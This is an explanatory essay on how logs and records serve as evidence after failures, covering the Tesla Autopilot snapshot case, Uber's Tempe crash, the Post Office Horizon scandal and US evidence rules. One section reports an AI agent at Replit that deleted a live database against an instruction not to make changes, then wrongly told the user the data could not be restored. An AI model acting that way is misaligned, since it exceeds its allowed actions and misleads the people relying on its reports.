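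## What happened when records were tested against real events?

A certificate describes a system before anything has gone wrong, so after an accident, investigators depend on the records the system made at the time and on whoever holds them. In the four cases below (two about cars, one about an AI agent and one about accounting software), the outcome depended heavily on whether anyone could get a second source.

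### The missing snapshot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla.

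After a crash like this, the car's computer packs its data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video of what the car's systems detected and commanded. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

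The file had been on Tesla's servers all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs learned this from the car's computers, which they obtained from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that the car had transmitted it. Tollefson (2025) reported in *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Todd Poses, later confirmed he had hired an anonymous hacker to help.

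Tesla's search could not distinguish a file that had never arrived from one that had arrived but was missing from the index. It was possible to tell them apart from the car's memory, which contained a record of sending the file. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that the plaintiffs' expert found the file's name, its path on Tesla's server and its checksum (a hash) there. The plaintiffs could use the hash to check whether a file that Tesla produced was the one the car had made.

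The plaintiffs accused Tesla of steering a police investigator away from the snapshot, trying to delete it from the server, and later trying to overwrite the copy in the car. Tesla called its failure to produce the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She declined to punish Tesla by entering judgment against it, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot. Electrek's claim that Tesla lied goes further than the court's findings. The recovered data showed where the file had been, but not what Tesla's staff had known or intended.

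### What the car's data settled

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts that were undisputed by June 2025. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not sound an alert about them or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, without indicating a cause. The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned it.

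Some of this data helped the plaintiffs and some helped Tesla, and each side could summarise it to suit its case. The order describes a visual alert 66 seconds before the crash and no others after that, except one when Autopilot switched off. Tesla later told the court that McGee had received an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Both counts can be right if several warnings came in the first nine of those seconds, which only Tesla's count covers.

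The parties still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking. Other questions needed evidence from outside the car. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down. He later testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, but also that he knew it was his job to watch the road. The plaintiffs' own expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that one could only speculate about whether he would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot.

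In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported. Poses said the recovered data was pivotal in convincing the jury.

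Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because of how the plaintiffs had used the missing file. It argued that they had spent much of the trial alleging a cover-up, even though the judge had already found that there wasn't one. It also argued that a company's handling of data after a crash cannot show that the car was defective beforehand. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew of the defects.

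Tesla's distinction is sound in principle, but the snapshot was also direct evidence of what the car had detected, whatever Tesla's reason for failing to produce it.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, did the same.

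### A crash that the logs explained

In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber again held the car's data, but this time it gave the data to a federal investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which published its findings in 2019.

Uber's logs recorded how the software classified each object, as well as the car's speed and braking. They showed that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each change made the software discard her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact,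 it delayed braking for another second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

A log of the car's movements alone would have shown that it braked too late. The extra fields let investigators trace the delay to particular design decisions, which engineers could then change.

The driving software's logs could not show why the safety operator, who was there to take over, did not do so in time. She told investigators that neither of her phones had been in use before the crash. A camera inside the car showed her looking down until about a second before the impact, and records from the streaming service Hulu showed a television programme playing on her account at the time. Hulu had kept those records for its own business and had no stake in the case. The records could not show whether she was watching or only listening, so the camera footage still mattered.

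### An agent's account of a deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

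When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had deleted the data and had "panicked". It also wrote that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it restored the data.

The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about whether it was permanent. As with Ash's report that a secret was gone, someone found the error by checking the system the agent had acted on. Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand.

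No database record could confirm or refute the agent's claim that it panicked. The agent gave that explanation after the deletion, in reply to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of the cause. A log kept by the database could show which command arrived, when, and with whose credentials. But Replit ran the agent, the database and the backups, so a customer who suspected the company would have had no independent copy of such a log. Lemkin could, however, check the restored data against what he knew he had entered.

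Masad responded by announcing that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation limits what an agent can do, whether or not its account of its actions is accurate.

### A computer that courts presumed was right

The Post Office Horizon case involved accounting software, not AI, but it is a clear example of what can happen when a court presumes that a computer record is reliable. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, kept the accounts of post office branches across the United Kingdom. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

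Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the requirement because the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered it impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

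A defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption. For Horizon, that evidence was mostly in Fujitsu's records of known errors and in the Post Office's files, while the people running branches had little more than the accounts on their screens. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, although her defence had challenged the system's reliability. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it should have about Horizon's problems.

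A system's general reliability is also a poor guide to whether a disputed entry is correct. Suppose a system serves 10,000 branches and each year creates false shortfalls at 15 of them, while theft causes real shortfalls at 20 others. The software is free of such errors at 99.85% of branches. But prosecutors look only at the 35 branches with shortfalls, and 43% of those shortfalls are false.

In a civil case against the Post Office, 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's error records. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the knowledge of the person running it. No one could have learned either fact from the branch accounts alone. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

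That statute dealt with the convictions but not the presumption, which still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it for criminal cases. It is hard to find a test that would catch another failure like Horizon without requiring an expert witness for every text message or breathalyser reading. One option would be to keep the presumption for simple devices but require a party that relies on complex software to disclose its error records and change history.

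### Authentic records and true ones

American federal courts distinguish more clearly between where a record came from and whether it is right. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person do this with a written certificate instead of appearing in court. The certificate can cover records generated by an electronic system or data copied from a device. Experts usually identify such copies by comparing hashes.

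According to the official note to the rule, a qualified person's certificate for a spreadsheet establishes only that the spreadsheet came from the computer, and the other side can still argue that its figures are unreliable. In the Tesla case, a matching hash could show that a file was the one the car had sent, but not that the car's radar had measured a distance correctly.

A party that meets this requirement may face others. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements made outside court, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. It exempts routine business records unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Because the rule applies to statements by people, courts have generally held that it does not cover what a machine produces without human input. An expert witness who relies on software must use reliable methods under Rule 702. When there is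 no expert, it is less clear which rule governs the software's reliability.

In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. That conclusion could be worthless even if a recording of the chat were authentic.

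To close this gap, proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standard for expert witnesses to "machine-generated evidence" that no expert presents. As Stone, of the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, summarises it, a party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient facts or data, came from reliable principles and methods, and reflected a reliable application of them to the case. This would put the burden on the party offering the output, whereas the English presumption puts it on the challenger.

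The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who drafted the proposal, reports that it received more than 70 written comments. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include any computer printout. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem.

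The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Lexvisio (2026) reported that the committee had scheduled a discussion with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

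Even if the committee revived the proposal, the rule might not cover the records in most disputes about agents. Bloomberg Law describes it as limited to output that amounts to an expert opinion, such as an analysis. A log entry recording that an agent sent an email at 10:02 is closer to an ordinary business record, as were Horizon's branch accounts. A party challenging such an entry would still have to use the existing rules, and would need access to the error reports, the delivery records or the machine itself.
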